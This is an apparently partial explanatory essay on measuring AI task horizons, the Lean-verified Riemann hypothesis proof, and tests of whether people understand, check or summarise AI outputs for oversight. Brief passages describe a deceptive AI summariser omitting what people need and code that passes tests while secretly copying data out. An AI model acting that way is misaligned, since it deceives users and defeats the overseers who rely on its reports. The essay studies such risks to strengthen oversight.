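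The doubling time is more robust because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every AI's horizon doubles and the time from one doubling to the next stays the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour ones, the growth from 1 to 16 hours is really growth from 1 to 8. That is three doublings instead of four, so a doubling time of 131 days would become 175.

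The error could also go in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for the average tester, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The testers' failures also affect how an AI's time horizon compares with human performance. If only one person in four can finish a task, and that person takes eight hours, it still counts as an eight-hour task. When the method used to score an AI is applied to the testers' successes and failures, their time horizon is only about 1.5 hours. Opus 4.6 completes about half of 12-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon about eight times as long as the testers'. A reader who assumes that a skilled professional completes nearly every 12-hour task might wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 is well behind.

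That doesn't make the model eight times as good as a professional. The testers had no project or colleagues depending on them, so they could give up on a task that an employee would have to finish. Some may have lacked the right speciality. With more time and a stronger reason to persist, they would probably have had a much longer horizon.

### Do the horizons hold in real work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's method were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times Google's. For the best AI available on 1 September, Naam puts the METR-style 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

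The 26.7 hours is an estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam's comparison converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, so it has the weaknesses of both scales. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request makes no sense or the necessary data doesn't exist.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. The AI in the table has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, and its 80% horizon would fall to 4 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall only from 64 minutes to about 45. If about 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would shrink 33-fold, as much as the gap Naam found for OpenAI. If 20% or more were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no meaningful 80% horizon.

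So impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, although a company's own researchers may ask for fewer of them than 19%. They can't as easily explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, because a constant share of impossible tasks shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Perhaps OpenAI's staff gave the AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down its success rate. Otherwise, progress on tidy, checkable tasks is carrying over to everyday work quite slowly. METR's results on the open-ended tasks also fit this second explanation.

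### Which conclusions survive

It is hard to dispute that horizons on checkable software tasks have grown very quickly. Estimates of the doubling time run from seven months, for the whole period since 2019, to 89 days, for models released since 2024. Even at the slowest rate, horizons more than triple each year. Of the critics who reanalysed METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the trend, and ErnestScribbler found it robust.

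Cotra's forecast is separate evidence. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, she predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of passing about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too low. The horizon now reported for GPT-6 Astra, a work week, is already close to 40 hours. Cotra also pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The agents' versions had flaws but were better than most people had expected, and this evidence doesn't depend on METR's curve.

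A single model's horizon is much less certain. METR's January figures put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480, and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which both models share, so their order is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, but the 50% difference in length is not. For models beyond 16 hours, even a twofold difference may reflect the estimated human times more than the AI.

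The latest result suggests that GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer about a week. Someone deciding whether to give Astra a week of their own work would still need to know how well anyone could check what it produces.

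## Checking an output, understanding it and summarising it

Suppose an AI has finished work that would take a person a week. The person who asked for it might check that it is correct, study it until they understand it, or rely on a summary. Each of these can happen without the others, so they are not three depths of the same activity.

Checking an output means verifying it, which doesn't require knowing why it is correct. Understanding an output includes being able to restate it accurately, use it and answer new questions about it. An accurate summary is shorter than the original, keeps its main claims and their conditions, and adds nothing the original doesn't support.

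Anyone who can multiply can verify that 8,051 = 83 × 97, but the multiplication doesn't show how somebody found the two factors. They come from writing 8,051 as 90² − 7², because a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b). A person who only multiplied can be just as sure of the result as a person who understands this, but only the second can use it to factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², in their head. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading every formal proof in a bulk release of mathematics by OpenAI and checking them all by computer, also without understanding any of them.

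People can also understand an argument that is wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians followed the proof and accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a case in which the argument fails. The theorem itself is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand.

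A student can summarise a paper accurately by repeating its abstract, yet be unable to answer a single question about it. A doctor who understands a drug trial well may still summarise it poorly, telling a patient that the drug "halves the risk" without mentioning that the risk fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. And a summary of Kempe's paper could be accurate even though the proof in the paper is false.

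### The feeling of understanding

People are bad at judging how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how a few of these devices work, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the devices had shown them how little they knew about how they work.

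Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker, or absent, when people rated their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots. It was stronger for devices with more visible parts, perhaps because people mistake what they can see for what they know. An AI's explanation might have the same effect, since every step is visible on the screen. So asking people whether they understood an output is a weak test of whether they did.

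Well-written text may make the problem worse. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that human authors usually leave traces of difficulty in a proof, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one). Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down. AI-written proofs can make routine and hard steps look equally easy, which makes the proofs pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

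### A proof in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-known "trivial" set, all lie on one line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that, as a consequence, the primes never stray too far from the pattern mathematicians expect on average.

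Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without an accompanying paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contains 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They described what they had checked in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check on university servers also finished without errors.

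### What the software checks

A Lean proof is a very long chain of small steps. A short program, the kernel, tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts them all, the final statement follows from the axioms, and it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. Something could still go wrong around the edges, so volunteers looked for several kinds of flaw:

| Possible flaw | What the volunteers did |
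|---|---|
| A step without a proof | Searched the files for "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a claim unproved, and found none |
| A false assumption among the axioms | Listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| A bug in the kernel | Ran several other kernels, written independently and in different programming languages |
| Hostile code in the files | Ran the kernels on an exported copy that contains only the proof and can't execute anything |
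| A theorem that only resembles the hypothesis | Compared it with Mathlib's own statement, using two separate tools |

One of the independent kernels, nanoda, checked 1,484,729 definitions and results in Rubinstein's run. Two other kernels come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound. Most mathematicians consider Lean's three axioms uncontroversial. One is a form of the axiom of choice, and the other two are rules about when Lean may treat two things as equal.

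Computer scientists and mathematicians therefore have little reason left to doubt the result, because an error would have to go undetected by kernels that share no code. According to Maier, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance of anything "fishy" at approximately zero.

### What people still have to read

No kernel can tell whether the theorem means what mathematicians think it means. Somebody has to read the statement. Mathlib's version says that for every complex number *s*,

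$$\zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \quad s \neq 1 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second condition leaves out the trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false, because $\zeta(-2) = 0$ and −2 is not on the line. The third is a precaution, because the zeta function has no value at 1 but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

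The danger here is a statement that is true for a trivial reason. A false statement does no harm, since nobody could prove it. But if somebody had defined $\zeta(s)$ to equal 1 for every *s*, the function would have no zeros, the theorem would hold automatically, and every kernel would accept the proof. So people must read the definitions as well as the final line.

In this case they had done much of that reading in advance. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result that they probably couldn't have proved with the wrong definitions. The tools were partly ready too. In December 2025 Jason Rute urged the Lean community to test Comparator, a program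 that matches a proof to its intended statement, before anyone really needed it (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

Alpöge's release also covers a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track, for instance, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For this hypothesis, the release supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that two of these use a "less than" sign to exclude genuine zeros that lie off the line, and would be false with "less than or equal to". A person has to confirm that the sign excludes only the zeros that mathematicians also exclude.

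An expert can understand a result and still summarise it badly by using the wrong name for it. Maier notes that "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" often refers to much broader families of L-functions. An expert who knows exactly what Alpöge proved would therefore be giving a bad summary by telling a newspaper that the generalised hypothesis is now a theorem.

### What the check didn't explain

Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians did know roughly where the argument came from. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. In simplified form, one builds a polynomial that vanishes *m* times over at each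 of the curve's *N* points. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so

$$N \times m \le d, \quad \text{which gives} \quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times over at each point in a set, the set can have at most 100 points. The limit is this low because the zeros are repeated, and finding repeated zeros requires differentiating the polynomial. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude's idea was to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need on the order of a thousand lifts.

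Anyone can repeat that description accurately without understanding why such a chain should work. Alpöge was partly in this position. He said that for the parts where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing an AI summary that might make no sense.

The size of the code isn't what makes the proof obscure. In September, Anthropic used Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and 129 pages became 13 million lines, as Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports. Mathematicians had understood that proof for decades, and they still have the 129 pages. For the Riemann hypothesis they had to start from the code, and they made quick progress:

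| Version | Length | Is anything missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof, 20 November | 17 million lines | No gaps, but no explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | It relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues' Lean proof, 25 November | 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition | No gaps |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, by 30 November | 73 pages | It takes some steps on trust, and lists them |

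The compact edition from Sernau's team at Anthropic cut the code by a factor of more than 200 and passed the same kinds of check. The prose accounts are less complete. Rubinstein's guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but only reduces that inequality to the thirteen unproved statements. Rubinstein and Adriazola also wrote their guides with AI, so a mathematician who learns the proof from these guides has to check the explanation too.

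### How long was the prose version?

Alpöge also had a prose version but decided not to publish it. He said in his announcement that it was more than 250,000 pages long, and the number became the best-known detail about the proof. On 23 November he wrote on X that it was a joke, and news outlets disagreed about what he meant.

Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the proof's real length as 60,000 pages, without a source. A Vietnamese report, VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026), says that figure came from an earlier joke about a different problem, Yang–Mills. This is more believable because it explains where the number came from. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Claude攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes the 250,000-page figure as an exaggeration rather than a careful count. Taiwan's 自由時報, in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*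 (2026), calls it a joke but adds that Alpöge hadn't made the number up.

Claude probably produced an enormous document, since Alpöge described how its first theorem begins. Its exact length is unknown but matters very little, because the checks covered the Lean files and not the prose. VnExpress cites the mathematician Scott Armstrong, who thinks that having an AI argue in Lean and then translate the result into ordinary language could make it ten times longer. The page count therefore doesn't show how long a good explanation would be.

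Readers were confused about more than the page count. 凤凰网 reports that some thought Alpöge had admitted an error when he called his code messy, and he had to explain that he wasn't withdrawing anything. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes how many people shared a supposed debunking of the proof. Lean's result was available to all of them, but most people get their mathematics from summaries.

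### Must a proof give understanding?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. Proofs are special, they say, because they give people a reason to believe something without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle people can go through the argument themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual defence of such proofs is that somebody could turn them into complete formal ones. But in their view, a formal version without ideas that people can take from it lacks what mathematicians wanted from a proof.

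The point about taking someone's word is weaker than it looks. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files for themselves, so nobody has to trust him, only the software. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem also rely on trust, in a small number of experts, because they have never read the proof and couldn't follow it. Being intelligible doesn't protect a proof from error either. A rival 940-page proof by a human, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's release. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, with AI coding agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

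Mathematicians who accept the machine check now regard the hypothesis as true. Yates points out that hundreds of earlier theorems were proved by assuming it. All of these now hold without that assumption, and none of them depends on an explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

The two sides disagree more about what a proof is for than about the facts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says that mathematicians use proof to validate discoveries, but that their main purpose is to find significant truths and understand how these connect. On this view, Lean has done the validation, and most of the mathematics is still to come. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) takes a similar position, welcoming the proof as a new dawn while telling students that understanding is the goal.

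Tao had warned three months earlier that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human could explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. In the past, progress at the first stage usually led to progress at the others, because people who solved a hard problem learned new techniques and taught them to students. AI can now do the first two stages without the rest. Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than anyone can explain them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion, which includes refereeing and exposition.

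Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof that nobody can explain "incomplete", even after a formal check. Such a proof can still be correct, so Tao can agree with the Lean community about the Riemann hypothesis while calling the work incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for this problem, has rules that are similar in spirit. According to 自由時報, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted.

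The Riemann proof is also evidence against applying Tao's rule too strictly. If Alpöge had waited until he could give the talk, nobody outside Anthropic could have begun to shorten or explain the proof. But publishing a proof before being able to explain it leaves the hard work to others, and the practice is becoming common. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up properly. A smaller result in August shows that people can work on understanding a proof while it is being formally checked. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied Claude's work to understand it, while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version that passed Comparator.

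### Which ability does oversight need?

In mathematics, someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs to understand the statement and have the proof verified. This can save a lot of work, since the statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line and the proof took 17 million lines. Understanding the proof matters to people who want to extend or teach it.

Software can be checked in the same way, without anyone understanding it, only when somebody can write down everything the program should do, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and requires a formal proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the company must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Few real programs are as simple to specify as sorting, and tests cover only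 the cases that somebody thought of. A payroll program could calculate every salary correctly and also copy the data to an outside server, and tests that check only the salaries would not detect the copying. The company can guard against dangers it foresees, for example by blocking the program's network access, much as the Lean volunteers worked from an inert copy. To catch the dangers it hasn't foreseen, it needs somebody who understands what the code does.

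Advice can't be checked by a kernel, as a formal proof can. Suppose an AI recommends surgery to a patient with knee pain and compares two operations. A doctor can verify every figure it cites, and the patient can read an accurate summary of the comparison, but the advice may still be bad because it leaves out physiotherapy. To notice that, someone has to understand the problem as well as the answer. The patient also knows things a fact-checker doesn't, such as how much pain they can put up with and whether they can take three months off work.

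Understanding a recommendation isn't enough here either, because patients can follow a persuasive but wrong one as easily as mathematicians followed Kempe's flawed proof. They would be safer with evidence from outside the argument, such as an opinion from a second doctor who hasn't seen the first one's, or a record of how earlier patients did after taking the AI's advice.

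## How to test whether people understand an AI output

People who say they understand an AI's advice may be mistaken, so testers have to give them a task that involves using it. Suppose an AI studies a hospital's records and reports that patients recover faster from an operation if they start walking the next day, except for patients over 80, who tend to fall. Testers could ask a nurse to summarise the report, answer questions about what follows from it, predict what the AI would recommend for new patients, or draw up a plan for a different operation. These tests measure somewhat different abilities, and the nurse could pass any of them without understanding the report.

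### Written summaries

A written summary shows whether the nurse picked out the main finding and its conditions. If the exception for patients over 80 is missing, the nurse probably overlooked it or didn't see that it mattered. But the nurse could get full marks by copying the report's key sentence and changing a few words, or could have an AI write the summary.

Examiners can make copying harder by asking for the content in a different form. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for people who decide whether to deploy an AI system. Such decisions often rest on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The decision-maker would retell part of the formal argument in plain language and their own words, and defend it without AI help. They would also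 respond to an AI-written text that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw, and say how the safety case would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weaker.

Decision-makers would also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on it. For example, someone may not know how a safety test works but need only its result. This is sensible because hardly anyone can follow every part of a long safety case. Barrett and colleagues worked out tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone. We therefore don't know whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who merely speak well about it.

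### Questions about what follows

The question "Should an 85-year-old start walking the next day?" only tests whether the nurse read the exception for patients over 80. A better question is "The ward has installed rails that prevent most falls. Should the advice for patients over 80 change?" The report doesn't contain the answer, so the nurse has to know why the exception is there. A nurse might still get it right by using common sense, without opening the report.

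*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested programmers on ideas they had used minutes earlier. The 52 participants wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

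Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they check an AI's code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Four of these 26 programmers ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. A manager who saw only the finished code would have thought the AI group understood Trio at least as well.

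How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Four participants who let it do all the work averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference is only a hint that asking for explanations helps.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show how people can pass a quiz without understanding. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. In a later pilot, people scrolled back and forth and used the code in some questions to work out the answers to others. For the main study, the researchers used screen recordings and spread the questions over several pages.

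The main study still had no group that took the quiz without doing the tasks first. Experienced programmers can probably answer some questions about Trio from general knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the AI group's 50% score came from what they learned in the session. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what people would remember a month later.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, and then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI raises performance while people use it but leaves their later unaided performance unchanged or lower. The size of the effect depends a lot on how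 the AI helps. A comprehension test therefore has to remove the AI, or it may measure the AI's ability instead of the person's.

### Predicting what the AI will do

An examiner could show the nurse 20 new patients and ask which ones the AI would advise to walk the next day. This test is easy to mark, because the examiner can run the AI on the same patients. But the nurse might do well just by noticing that the AI never recommends early walking on Ward C, without realising that the hospital puts its oldest patients there. That shortcut would fail if the hospital moved those patients to another ward.

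*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ability to predict an AI's decisions with their ability to state its rule. The 200 participants saw wavy line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A peak in one short stretch of the line meant class A, and a dip there meant class B. The rest of the line had similar peaks and dips, so coloured shading marked the stretch that counted. There was no real AI, and the researchers had written the rule themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation was. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, and then described the rule in their own words.

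For 51 of the participants, the shading was always in the right place. Of these, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, but only 12 of the 23 named the real rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Someone who guesses gets 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so luck can't explain the other 11 good scores. Some of these people may have learned the rule but been unable to describe it, since a wavy line is hard to put into words. Others may have used a shortcut that happened to work. Researchers could find out by testing people on charts where the real rule and the one they described lead to different predictions. Someone who says the AI goes by the overall trend, for example, could get a rising line with a dip in the shaded stretch.

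Some people could also state the rule but not use it. In another group, which saw shading that covered only 85% of the right stretch, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them predicted 16 or more charts correctly. The misplaced shading made even the right rule harder to apply, and a short answer that mentioned "peaks" could count as correct. Still, an examiner who used only one of the two tests would have misjudged many of these participants.

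Asking people how well they understood would have been a worse test. In the group with the least accurate shading, 52.5% of predictions were correct, barely better than guessing, yet 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect shading, 59% agreed. Similarly, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people who oversaw AI agents were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

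### Using the idea on a new problem

To draw up a recovery plan for a different operation, the nurse has to work out which parts of the report still apply. Such a plan is harder to fake than a summary. But an experienced nurse might write a good plan without the report, so the examiner needs to know how well the nurse would have done before reading it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns linked to particular plans. They kept the patterns that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles,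 and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, because advancing the pawn would weaken Black's position. A grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained why the detour helped. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

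Schut and colleagues give the overall results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

If both sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. However, their difficulty varied, and no comparison group solved both sets without the lesson. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for odd moves because the puzzles came from AlphaZero. The study is good evidence that top players can learn something from a far stronger program, but it can't show exactly what they learned.

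A correct move doesn't prove that a player understood the plan behind it. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero but missed an important queen move later in the plan. After the lesson, the same player failed a new puzzle on that idea. Other answers counted as mistakes even though the grandmaster had mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before playing a different one.

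### How much understanding is enough?

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, for anyone responsible for an AI's work. To meet it, a person must be able to check more than whether an output sounds right, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one can't make up for failing at another.

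People would have to show these abilities without AI help, because they may need them when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Programmers would trace planted bugs and explain the assumptions behind a design. Doctors would work through cases without an AI summary and review patient charts that contain planted errors.

The proposal doesn't include a passing score. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they illustrate this with a sketched curve rather than measurements. If oversight worsens gradually instead, any threshold is a choice about how much risk to accept, and it should be higher for a surgeon than for someone who approves holiday photos.

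*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral exam for researchers at AI companies. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible. Those people can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain the design, what the code does and why the team made its choices. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what is generally known in the field. The team fails if its understanding has even one critical gap, and the company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the work.

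An oral exam makes it harder to rely on a memorised summary, because the auditors can follow up on any answer. To prevent cramming, they give short notice, and the researchers must say if they learned something only after finishing the work. The auditors can examine a random sample of projects instead of all of them. As with rare losses on GDPval, the number they need depends on the failure rate. If 25% of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. This assumes that the auditors never pass a team that should fail. If they wrongly pass half of those teams, they would detect failures in only 12.5% of projects when the true rate is 25%, and would need 35 audits instead of 17.

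Counting how often people comment on each other's code would be cheaper than an audit. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had roughly halved since early 2024. This suggests that people are reading less carefully, but it could also mean that the code needs fewer comments. An audit would measure understanding more directly, although no company has tried one and the grading rules are still rough.

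### Who marks the summary?

Auditors can only grade answers about work they understand. If no available expert understands an AI's output, nobody can compare a summary with the original and say what is missing. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim describes the same problem with scoring the AI itself. When a chess program recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, we don't conclude that the program made a mistake. In fields where the best people are far from perfect and there is no objective measure, we may have no reliable way to grade the answers.

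One solution is to use the AI's own answers as the answer key, as Schut and colleagues did when they counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test for chess ideas that only a machine has, in which people predict how the machine would classify new positions. This key is correct by definition when the test is about what the AI will do. But when the test is about medicine or biology, the key may repeat the AI's mistakes, and a nurse who objects to a bad recommendation would then score lower than a colleague who accepts it.

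An examiner can test understanding without a complete answer key by planting a change in the text. The examiner makes two versions of the hospital report, one in which patients over 80 tend to fall and one in which patients with diabetes do, and gives each nurse one at random. A marker who knows nothing about medicine can check whether each summary names the group in that nurse's version. Nurses who rely on general knowledge will probably write about older patients whichever version they get. Both versions should make sense, because the test is meant to show whether readers took in the text, not whether they can spot an error.

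A nurse could still pass by copying the changed sentence. A better test is to change a fact and see whether the reader's conclusion changes too. If one version says that falls happen only on the first day after the operation, a good summary should say that patients over 80 can start walking on the second day. But the examiner has to know what follows from each change, which is easy for a hospital report and may be impossible for a theory that nobody understands.

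The examiner can also mark a summary by giving it to someone who has to use it. In a 2026 experiment, researchers graded AI-written summaries this way. They generated 48 artificial languages with grammar rules based on real ones, such as a fixed word order and an ending for plurals. A strong model saw 100 short phrases with translations and wrote a summary of the grammar, which in one version was about a hundred words long. A weaker student model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. It also had a list of word meanings, so it needed the summary only for the grammar. The researchers could mark every translation because they had made the languages.

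Gemma translated 43% of the phrases correctly with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, about the same as the 40% it got with all 100 examples. It got 50% with both a summary and the examples. A summary of the wrong language's grammar didn't help, which shows that Gemma was using the content. Gemma also did better with Opus's summary than with the complete rulebook used to create the language, because Opus had put the rules in a form that Gemma could apply more easily.

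Claude Sonnet 4.6 could translate 93% of the phrases itself, close to Opus's 99%, but its summaries helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. For one language, Sonnet's summary gave the wrong word order. A poor summary is therefore weak evidence that its writer didn't understand, and examiners should combine summaries with another test.

Whether a summary appears to help also depends on the later task. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with a summary than with the word list alone. But when it judged whether a translation was correct, the summary raised its accuracy from 51%, about the level of guessing, to 64%. A later task can also fail to reveal important omissions. If a rule affects one phrase in 200, a test of 40 random phrases has an 82% chance of including none that the rule affects. A summary of safety research could likewise leave out a rare but dangerous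 result and still score well.

The student in this experiment is a model standing in for a person who relies on an AI's summary. A model is convenient because it can take thousands of tests and cannot already know an invented language. But people misread texts in different ways from models. Gemma, for example, translated worse when the summaries became too long, and a careful human reader might not. In practice, people could also ask the AI questions. The researchers suggest giving people a summary of a body of research and asking them to predict the results of the original experiments. Researchers could test a person's own understanding by having that person write the summary and somebody else use it. The experiment also assumes that the summariser is honest, and a deceptive AI could leave out what people most needed to know.

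### An illustrative protocol

The following example protocol tests how complicated an AI-written report can get before biology graduates stop understanding it. All its scores are invented.

Researchers build simulated ecosystems with rules such as "when beetles are scarce, frogs eat snails". An AI experiments with each ecosystem and writes a report on how it works. The test questions ask whether a population would rise or fall after a change that the report doesn't discuss, such as the removal of all beetles. The researchers get the correct answers by running the simulation, so nobody has to understand the report to mark the test.

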